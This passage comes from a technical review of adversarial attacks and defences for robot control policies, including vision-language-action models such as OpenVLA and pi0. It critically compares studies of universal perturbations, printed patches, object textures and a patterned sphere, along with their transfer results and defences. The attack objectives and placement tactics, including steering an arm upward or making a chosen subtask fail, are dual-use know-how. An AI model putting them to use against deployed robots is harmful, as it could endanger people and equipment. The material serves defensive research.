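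IBC looks like the exception, but only its results on Lift and Push-T can test this. It almost never succeeded on Can or Square even without an attack, so its results on those tasks don't measure robustness.

On Push-T, the evidence suggests that the attack on IBC was weak, not that the policy was strong. IBC's own perturbation reduced its score to 57%, according to the white-box results. Perturbations computed on the other four methods, without any access to IBC, reduced it to between 24% and 47%, while random noise left it at 64%. Damaging perturbations therefore existed, and the white-box attack had missed them. (The paper's transfer results give 14% for IBC's own perturbation, which contradicts the 57% and makes IBC look weaker still.)

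A possible reason is the loss function. If the perturbation raises the energy of the demonstrator's action above that of an action one millimetre away, the loss goes up, but the arm moves almost exactly as before.

### Transfer to other policies

The revision also tests perturbations on policies whose weights the attacker doesn't have. In the grey-box tests, the victim is a policy trained separately with the same method, and in the black-box tests it is trained with a different method. Each result comes from 60 or 90 runs, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by 10 to 13 percentage points. Transfer was weak in both cases on Lift, but on Can the perturbation for Diffusion Policy reduced plain cloning's success rate to 1%.

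Random noise alone reduced LSTM-GMM's success rate on Lift to 41%, so a transferred perturbation that leaves it at 40% has about the same effect as noise.

The earlier version gives the following success rates on Can, in per cent. The rows show where the perturbation came from and the columns show the victim. IBC is missing as a victim because it had failed to learn the task:

| Perturbation | Plain cloning | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BET |
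|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 62 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| From plain cloning | 0 | 66 | 42 | 88 |
| From LSTM-GMM | 18 | 0 | 72 | 68 |
| From IBC | 72 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| From Diffusion Policy | 2 | 24 | 0 | 70 |
| From VQ-BET | 34 | 64 | 42 | 4 |

Diffusion Policy was the best surrogate for attacking the other methods, and IBC was useless as one. This is not surprising, since the gradients of a policy that can't do the task are little help in disrupting one that can. As with the VGG networks and GoogLeNet, transfer was often lopsided. On Square, the perturbation for Diffusion Policy reduced plain cloning and LSTM-GMM to 0%, but no perturbation from another method brought Diffusion Policy below 94%.

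Kalra and colleagues also report that perturbations computed on Lift transfer to other tasks, which would make them universal in one of the more demanding senses. On Can, these perturbations reduced the success rate of LSTM-GMM by 40% and of Diffusion Policy by 45%. Noise hardly affected either policy on Can, so this looks like real transfer. Kalra and colleagues claim a similar drop for VQ-BET in the text, but their table lists 0%.

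The evidence is weaker on Square. The largest drop was 38.9%, for LSTM-GMM, but random noise had reduced that policy from 82% to 36%, a drop of 56%. The Lift perturbation apparently did less harm to it than noise did. The drops for the other two methods were 6.6% and 11.4%.

### Does precision make a task easier to attack?

Kalra and colleagues argue that harder tasks are easier to attack because they leave less room for error. A gripper that is a centimetre off may still pick up the cube, but a nut won't go onto the rod with the same error. Diffusion Policy's results in the revision fit this account, since it kept almost half its successes on Lift and none on Can. In the earlier version, it scored zero on all three tasks, so the perturbation budget was too large to show any difference between the tasks.

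Chen and colleagues had used about half that budget, 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, against another version of Diffusion Policy. The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 runs each. The targeted attacks tried to make the policy output one particular action all the time:

| Perturbation | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Random noise | 100 | 88 | 82 |
| Fixed, any wrong action | 80 | 10 | 4 |
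| Fixed, targeted | 94 | 8 | 0 |
| New for each frame, any wrong action | 62 | 2 | 0 |
| New for each frame, targeted | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed perturbations left performance on Lift mostly intact and ruined it on the other two tasks, which is good independent support for the idea. The last row shows that, on Lift, the arm can evidently tolerate a variety of errors but not a consistent push in one direction. The fixed perturbation could not produce such a push, much as it failed to steer the surgical robot.

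On that robot, the fixed perturbation did more harm in suturing than in debridement. Suturing presumably needs more precision, so this is some evidence from outside simulation that precise tasks are more vulnerable. In 620 physical trials, the success rate fell by 61% on average across all the attacks that Jin and colleagues tried.

Chen and colleagues also tried a printed-style patch, placed at random on the simulated table and covering about 5% of the image. On Lift, the patch had no effect on one of two policies, and the other still succeeded in 82% of runs. On a harder task, hanging a tool on a small frame, one policy's success rate fell from 86% to 2%. However, a patch of random noise reduced it to 12%, so the adversarial pattern caused very little of the drop. Policies may fail at precise tasks simply because something unfamiliar is in view.

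None of these experiments isolates precision. Can and Square also involve more stages than Lift, which gives errors more time to build up, and no experiment changed only the thickness of the rod or the size of the bin. The results are also mixed. Diffusion Policy was much safer from other methods' perturbations on Square (94% to 98%) than on Can (42% to 72% for those from methods that had learned the task), although Square is the harder task. Precision probably determines how much a given error in the action harms performance, while the size of the error that the perturbation causes depends on the policy.

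### Random action selection and the image encoder

Kalra and colleagues conjecture that IBC and Diffusion Policy are relatively robust because both build their actions from random starting points. They didn't test this, and their results make it doubtful. Diffusion Policy is just as random on Can as on Lift, yet it failed completely on Can. They also point out that a fixed perturbation affects every denoising step in the same way, so the errors can add up. For IBC, they suggest that comparing many candidate actions provides some redundancy. Varying the number of candidates would test that, but they leave such experiments to future work.

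Another possible explanation concerns transfer. All five methods pass the camera images through the same type of network, a ResNet-18, before choosing an action. Each trains its own copy, so the weights differ, but the copies may have learned similar features. Kalra and colleagues tested part of this by adding perturbations made for ResNet-18 policies to policies with a larger encoder, ResNet-50. The success rates of the ResNet-50 policies, in per cent without and with the perturbation, were:

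| Method | Lift | Can | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 100 → 75 | 70 → 34 | 62 → 20 |
| LSTM-GMM | 100 → 25 | 25 → 0 | 56 → 21 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 → 100 | 88 → 30 | 78 → 54 |
| VQ-BET | 100 → 98 | 70 → 70 | 65 → 29 |

A perturbation can transfer between policies whose encoders differ, and a larger encoder alone doesn't prevent this. The paper describes all the methods as highly vulnerable on Can and Push-T, but VQ-BET's performance on Can did not drop. The two encoders also belong to the same family, and the ResNet-50 policies were not compared against random noise. A test with an unrelated type of encoder would better show whether the shared design matters.

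Chen and colleagues found that, over 1,000 images, their perturbations changed the encoder's output far more than random noise did, and they concluded that the encoder is the part under attack. The encoder clearly amplifies the disturbance. But all the policy's visual input passes through the encoder, so any successful attack on the image would have to change its output.

### Defences for imitation policies

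Kalra and colleagues tried randomised smoothing, in which the policy averages its actions over 100 copies of each observation, each with different random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on Lift and 0.05 on Push-T, values they chose so that the policies would still work without an attack. Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues developed for classifiers, would be another natural defence to try, because the attack on an imitation policy uses the same loss and demonstrations as the policy's training.

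Adding random noise during training is simpler but may not help. *REFINE-DP* (2026), which trains diffusion policies for humanoid robots, reports that fine-tuning with noise on the robot's observed state made the predictions unstable instead of more robust. The test didn't involve an attacker.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, limit how sharply a policy can react to its input. A policy has a Lipschitz constant of L if a change of size d in the observation never changes the action by more than L × d. With an L of 5, for instance, a perturbation of 0.03 can shift the action by at most 0.15. They proved that the largest possible loss of return, Θ, then satisfies

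$$\Theta \le \alpha L \epsilon$$

where α depends on the task and grows quickly as the discount γ approaches 1. The guarantee covers every perturbation within the budget, fixed or not.

In practice, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. For policies that choose actions at random, α is the maximum reward per step divided by (1 − γ)². With a maximum reward of 1 and a γ of 0.99, α is 10,000, while the discounted return can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if L × ε is below 0.01. In the test on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, L was 10 and ε was 0.1, so L × ε was 1.

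The measured gains are better evidence. With a budget of 0.03, the simulated walker's average return under the worst attack rose from 1,394 to 2,268, and the humanoid's rose from 2,348 to 3,548. Returns in undisturbed runs barely fell. The gains on two other tasks were small, and the walker's returns varied widely from run to run.

These policies received a short list of numbers describing the body, not camera images. The method calculates L by multiplying together one number for each layer, which gives a loose upper limit that can be very large for a deep network. With 18 layers and a factor of 2 for each, the limit would be 262,144.

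For camera-based policies, the most promising results so far come from retraining the image encoder on perturbed images. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) does this for robot models that follow language instructions, and finds that the resulting change to one policy's weights can also protect policies specialised for other tasks. How well this works depends on which attacks the training covered. Such evidence is still rare, since most of the defences for robot control listed in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) were tested in simulators such as MuJoCo, where policies typically receive joint positions and speeds instead of images.

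## Robots that follow language instructions

Each imitation policy in the robot-arm experiments learned a single task. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a much larger policy that also learns from demonstrations, but it takes in a written instruction along with the camera images. The same model can open a drawer or put a bowl on a plate, depending on the instruction. A universal perturbation against a VLA model must therefore work across tasks as well as across frames and episodes.

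### From image and instruction to movement

The usual victim in this research is OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, break it down into four parts:

1. The image encoder divides the camera image into tiles and describes each tile by a list of numbers, called features.
2. A projector converts the features into the format in which the language model receives words.
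3. The language model processes the converted features together with the instruction.
4. The action output turns the result into seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper.

Part of OpenVLA's encoder is similar to CLIP, whose encoders can also be fooled by universal perturbations. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 bins and picks one. π₀, which also controlled the surgical robot, instead produces a sequence of continuous actions, using a method related to Diffusion Policy.

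Most of the perturbations described so far require the attacker to alter the image after the camera has recorded it. An attacker who can reach only the robot's workspace can instead leave a printed patch or a painted object in the camera's view. Such a patch often covers about 5% of the image, and its pattern has to work from different angles and distances, even when the arm partly blocks it.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced printable patches that make an image classifier output a chosen label in any scene. When they photographed a table with their "toaster" sticker on it, VGG-16 classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence.

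### The first patches against OpenVLA

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) were among the first to try patches on VLA models, in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They used LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites vary the layout, the objects and the goal, respectively, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps. Each suite had its own version of OpenVLA.

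Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so changing OpenVLA's choice of bin may hardly alter the movement. The researchers' main objective therefore measures distance instead of counting changed choices:

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_i \big(\bar y_i(x+\delta) - y_i^{\text{far}}\big)^2$$

Here δ is the patch, ȳᵢ is the probability-weighted average of the bins for movement i, and yᵢ^far is the end of the range furthest from the correct value. If the correct action is a small move to the left, the patch should cause the largest possible move to the right.

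Without a patch, the four models succeeded in 76.5% of runs on average. Success fell to 71.7% with a patch of random noise and to zero with the strongest version of the attack. The movements under this attack differed from the correct ones by only about 18% of the largest possible amount, so moderate errors were enough to make every run fail. The researchers fitted this patch on the model for the Long suite, and it worked equally well on the models for the other suites.

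They then tested a patch on a real robot arm in 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of them. They give no failure rate for the arm without the patch, so it may have failed some of these trials for other reasons.

Some of the patches closely resemble the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from only a few kinds of robot, filmed from a few angles.

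### Shifting features that models share

Lu and colleagues fitted one patch on a surrogate, OpenVLA-7B, and tested it on models they did not inspect. Their method, UPA-RFAS, mainly targets the features near the start of the model instead of the final actions, because different models may represent images in similar ways:

$$\max_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\Big[\Delta\big(f_s(\tilde x),\, f_s(x)\big)\Big]$$

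Here x̃ is the image x with the patch δ pasted in, T is a random position, angle and skew, f_s is the surrogate's encoder and projector, and Δ measures how much the features change.

The argument for transfer rests on an assumption called linear alignment. It supposes that a fixed matrix A roughly translates the surrogate's features into those of the victim, f_v:

$$f_v(x) = f_s(x)\,A + e(x), \qquad \|e(\tilde x)-e(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

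The term e(x) is whatever the translation misses, and the patch may change it by at most ε. It follows that

$$\|f_v(\tilde x)-f_v(x)\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|f_s(\tilde x)-f_s(x)\|_2 - \varepsilon$$

where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector. If this factor is 0.5, ε is 2 and the patch shifts the surrogate's features by 10, the victim's features must shift by at least 3. With a factor of 0.1, the lower limit is negative and guarantees nothing.

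To check the assumption, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map between the features of two models. It explained about 65% of the variance, so the features overlap considerably but not fully. They give no values for σ_min(A) or ε. They also suggest that the models share a low-dimensional subspace, in which case σ_min(A) could be close to zero, making the guarantee meaningless. A patch could still transfer by shifting features inside that subspace. But a shift in features need not change the robot's movement, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

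The measure Δ rewards both the size of the shift and a change in its direction. Other parts of the method draw the model's attention to the patch, make the patch's features resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left", and oppose the patch with small per-image perturbations during optimisation. In one test, removing both feature terms raised the victim's success rate from 61.5% to 85.75%. Removing any one of the other parts raised it by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance with 400 runs per figure.

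### Results on models the attacker did not inspect

Two of the victims were versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate successor to OpenVLA. One was a single model trained on all four suites (OpenVLA-oft-w), and the other was a set of four models, each tuned on one suite. The third victim, π₀, differs from OpenVLA in both design and training. The table gives average success rates in per cent, including the best result for patches with the objectives from the 2024 study:

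| Victim | No patch | 2024 objectives, simulated data | UPA-RFAS, simulated data | 2024 objectives, real-world data | UPA-RFAS, real-world data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25 | 41.25 | 5.75 | 65.00 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-oft, tuned separately | 97.00 | 60.75 | 43.50 | 84.50 | 61.50 |
| π₀ | 92.00 | 88.50 | 86.00 | 89.00 | 83.50 |

With simulated data, the patch almost completely disabled the jointly trained model. The separately tuned models succeeded in only 3% of runs in Long, the suite on which the surrogate had also been tuned, but in 43% to 66% of runs in the other three suites. Several older patches lowered success in Long just as much. Against π₀, UPA-RFAS lowered success by only 6 to 8.5 points. These transfer tests didn't include a random patch, so it is unclear how much of that drop depends on the patch's pattern.

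The paper calls the setting with real-world data "physical", but only the surrogate's training data came from real robots. The victims ran in the LIBERO simulator in both settings. An appendix describes a qualitative demonstration on a real robot, which attempted three tasks three times each with the patch in view and failed every time. This demonstration also had no random patch for comparison.

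### Pattern and placement

A year later, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, reran UPA-RFAS beside a random patch and their own new method. They placed each patch, a square 25 centimetres across, beneath an object that the robot had to handle. The surrogate was FastWAM, a world action model of the kind that *SteerTrace* attacks. Their method maximises the change in its features just before the action output. All the optimised patches came from Long, and the tests covered all four suites, with 400 runs per figure. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

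| Model | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | New method (cosine version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50 | 62.25 | 48.75 | 32.50 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 81.00 | 36.75 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 74.50 | 38.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 66.25 | 50.00 |
| π₀ | 93.00 | 76.25 | 49.00 | 26.00 |

Both optimised patches did more harm than the random one on every model, so the pattern matters. But the random patch alone lowered π₀'s success rate by almost 17 percentage points, and from 85% to 44% in Long. Without such a control, a drop in success can't be attributed to the adversarial pattern. π₀ was also much less resistant than the 2025 figures implied, although the surrogate and the patch's size and position had all changed.

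The patch's position mattered about as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved their patch to three fixed spots on the table, π₀ succeeded in 50.5% to 82.5% of runs, compared with 26% when the patch was beneath an object. In the least harmful spot, the optimised patch did less damage than a random one beneath the object. Lu and colleagues had concluded that the position of their patch made no difference, but they based this on only three real-robot trials.

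An attacker can also use the patch's position to choose which part of a task fails. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch beneath the second object. The robots completed only 7 of 300 runs, and in 90% of the failures they had handled the first object correctly. This test also did not include a random patch. The researchers also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot, with details in a supplement.

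### A texture that pushes the arm upward

A patch on the table stays where it is, while a pattern painted on an object moves with it. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, computed a single surface texture for a plate or a bowl and used it in all ten tasks of a LIBERO suite. They also tried to control the movement. With F as the model's action, L as the instruction, θ as the texture and a* as the target, the objective is

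$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks, frames}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde x_\theta, L),\, a^*\big)\Big]$$

In the main experiments, a* was the strongest possible upward command, +1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The victims were OpenVLA and π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, and the attacker had access to their gradients. The table shows success rates in per cent over 100 runs, and how much each texture raised the vertical command on average, compared with the model's command for the same situation without it:

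| Model, suite and object | No change | Noise texture | UniTexture | Upward shift, noise | Upward shift, UniTexture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial, plate | 84 | 80 | 53 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial, bowl | 84 | 53 | 25 | 0.006 | −0.024 |
| OpenVLA, Goal, plate | 80 | 67 | 58 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| OpenVLA, Goal, bowl | 80 | 62 | 29 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| π₀.₅, Spatial, plate | 99 | 97 | 33 | 0.018 | 0.106 |
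| π₀.₅, Spatial, bowl | 99 | 98 | 40 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| π₀.₅, Goal, plate | 97 | 97 | 77 | 0.004 | 0.066 |
| π₀.₅, Goal, bowl | 97 | 95 | 72 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

OpenVLA failed most often in the one case where the texture moved the arm slightly the wrong way. Like the surgical robot, it was easy to disrupt but hard to steer. The textures did steer π₀.₅, and they biased its commands upward in all ten Spatial tasks.

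The effect of such a bias depends on the task. When Dai and colleagues used the plate in Spatial to push π₀.₅ toward a downward command, the model still succeeded in 91% of runs, compared with 33% for the upward command. They explain that the arm has to move down to reach objects, so a downward push often agrees with the right action. With sideways, forward and backward targets, the model succeeded in 38% to 68% of runs.

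Textures transferred better from π₀.₅ to OpenVLA than the other way around. Those made for π₀.₅ reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 26% and 61%, while π₀.₅ still succeeded 92% to 97% of the time with textures made for OpenVLA. OpenVLA is generally sensitive to how objects look, since plain noise on the bowl lowered its success rate by 31 points in Spatial. All of these experiments took place in simulation.

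### A patterned sphere

The attacks on π₀ and OpenVLA so far used gradients from the victim or a surrogate. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used no gradients. They optimised the pattern on a sphere of 3-centimetre radius by comparing how the robot behaved with slightly different patterns. The objective gave the most weight to task failure and also rewarded deviations from the hand's normal path and abrupt changes of direction.

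The attack targeted π₀ and RDT, another VLA model, in 13 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The sphere appeared at random positions where at least two of the three cameras could see it. On a tidy table, it reduced average success from 57.1% to 25.7% for RDT and from 75.1% to 36.4% for π₀. In a harder mode, with unfamiliar lighting and irrelevant objects, success fell from 33.5% to 2.1% for RDT and from 35.4% to 1.9% for π₀.

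The paper takes the near-zero success rates as evidence that complex scenes make the models more vulnerable. The attack did remove a larger share of the models' normal successes in these scenes than on the tidy table. But the drops in percentage points were slightly smaller, because the models already failed about two thirds of the time without the attack.

Yang and colleagues also tried five of the tasks on a real two-armed robot, with a printed version of the sphere. The success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π₀. These are the most detailed real-robot results among these studies, but Yang and colleagues don't report the number of runs. They also report no results for a plain sphere, in simulation or on the real robot, so part of the drop might have come from having a new object in the workspace, whatever its pattern.

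### Which kinds of universality the experiments tested

All these patterns stay the same across frames and episodes. They differ in how far the tests went beyond the tasks and models used to compute them:

| Attack | Tasks | Models | Random or plain control | Real-robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches from 2024 | Computed on one suite, tested on four | Versions of OpenVLA | Yes | 100, with 43% attack success |
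| UPA-RFAS (2025) | Computed on one suite, tested on four | Large drops on OpenVLA-OFT, small ones on π₀ | Not in the transfer tests | Three tasks, three times |
| Patch beneath an object | Computed on one suite, tested on four | Large drops on four other models | Yes, except when choosing the object | Disruption reported |
| UniTexture | Ten tasks, then a second suite | Strong transfer in one direction only | Yes | None |
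| Patterned sphere | 13 tasks, all used to compute it | Two, both used to compute it | No | Five tasks |

The patch beneath an object is the best evidence of universality across both tasks and models. The sphere works on two models, but this doesn't show whether it would work on a third.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, describe a patch that is universal only across the frames of a single run. They compute it from the opening frames and leave it unchanged for the rest. They report that it significantly reduced success in simulation and on real robots. The attacker needs less information about the run but has to compute the patch while the robot is working.

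### Defences and replies

The 2024 study tested its patches against four existing defences for image classifiers, and most of the defences failed to stop them. Newer defences use information that a classifier doesn't have, such as the position of the robot's arm.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for areas of the image that hold the model's attention for no reason connected with the arm. It tries several edits on each area and favours those that release the model's attention and make its choice of action more certain. It needs no extra training. Against a 2024 patch, it raised OpenVLA's success over 40 tasks from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 40.8% for a faster version of an earlier patch remover. Across four attacks, success ranged from 38.3% to 54.6%. If OpenVLA's normal rate is about 76%, as in the 2024 tests, the defence restores half to nearly three quarters of it. A decision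 takes 0.55 seconds on average, which may be too slow for some tasks.

Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, first examined why patches work across tasks. They found that several patches, including UPA-RFAS, produce features like those of a robot arm, as if a second arm were in the scene. A patch can evidently produce these features without looking like a robot to people. Lu and colleagues had relied on appearance when they judged that their patch didn't imitate objects. *VLA-Hijack* (2026), a patch computed on one surrogate model for use on others, instead suppresses the features of the real arm.

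The defence uses joint sensors and the camera's known position to work out where the arm should appear. It then compares this with where the robot-like features are:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}$$

Here πₖ is the share of the robot-like evidence at tile k, and dₖ is the distance from that tile to the nearest one where the arm should be. If all the evidence is on tiles where the arm should be, D is 0. If half of it is on a patch ten tiles away, D is about 7.1. When D exceeds a threshold, the defence hides the tiles that contribute most to it.

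The researchers also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it. They computed patches that kept D low or preserved the features of the real arm, and both kinds did less damage to the robot's performance. They report that the defence also helped on a real robot. The defence depends on accurate joint readings and a calibrated camera, and it would not detect a patch that disrupts the model without changing how the model represents the arm. The tests didn't include Liu and colleagues' patch, which targets the features just before the action output and might be such a patch.
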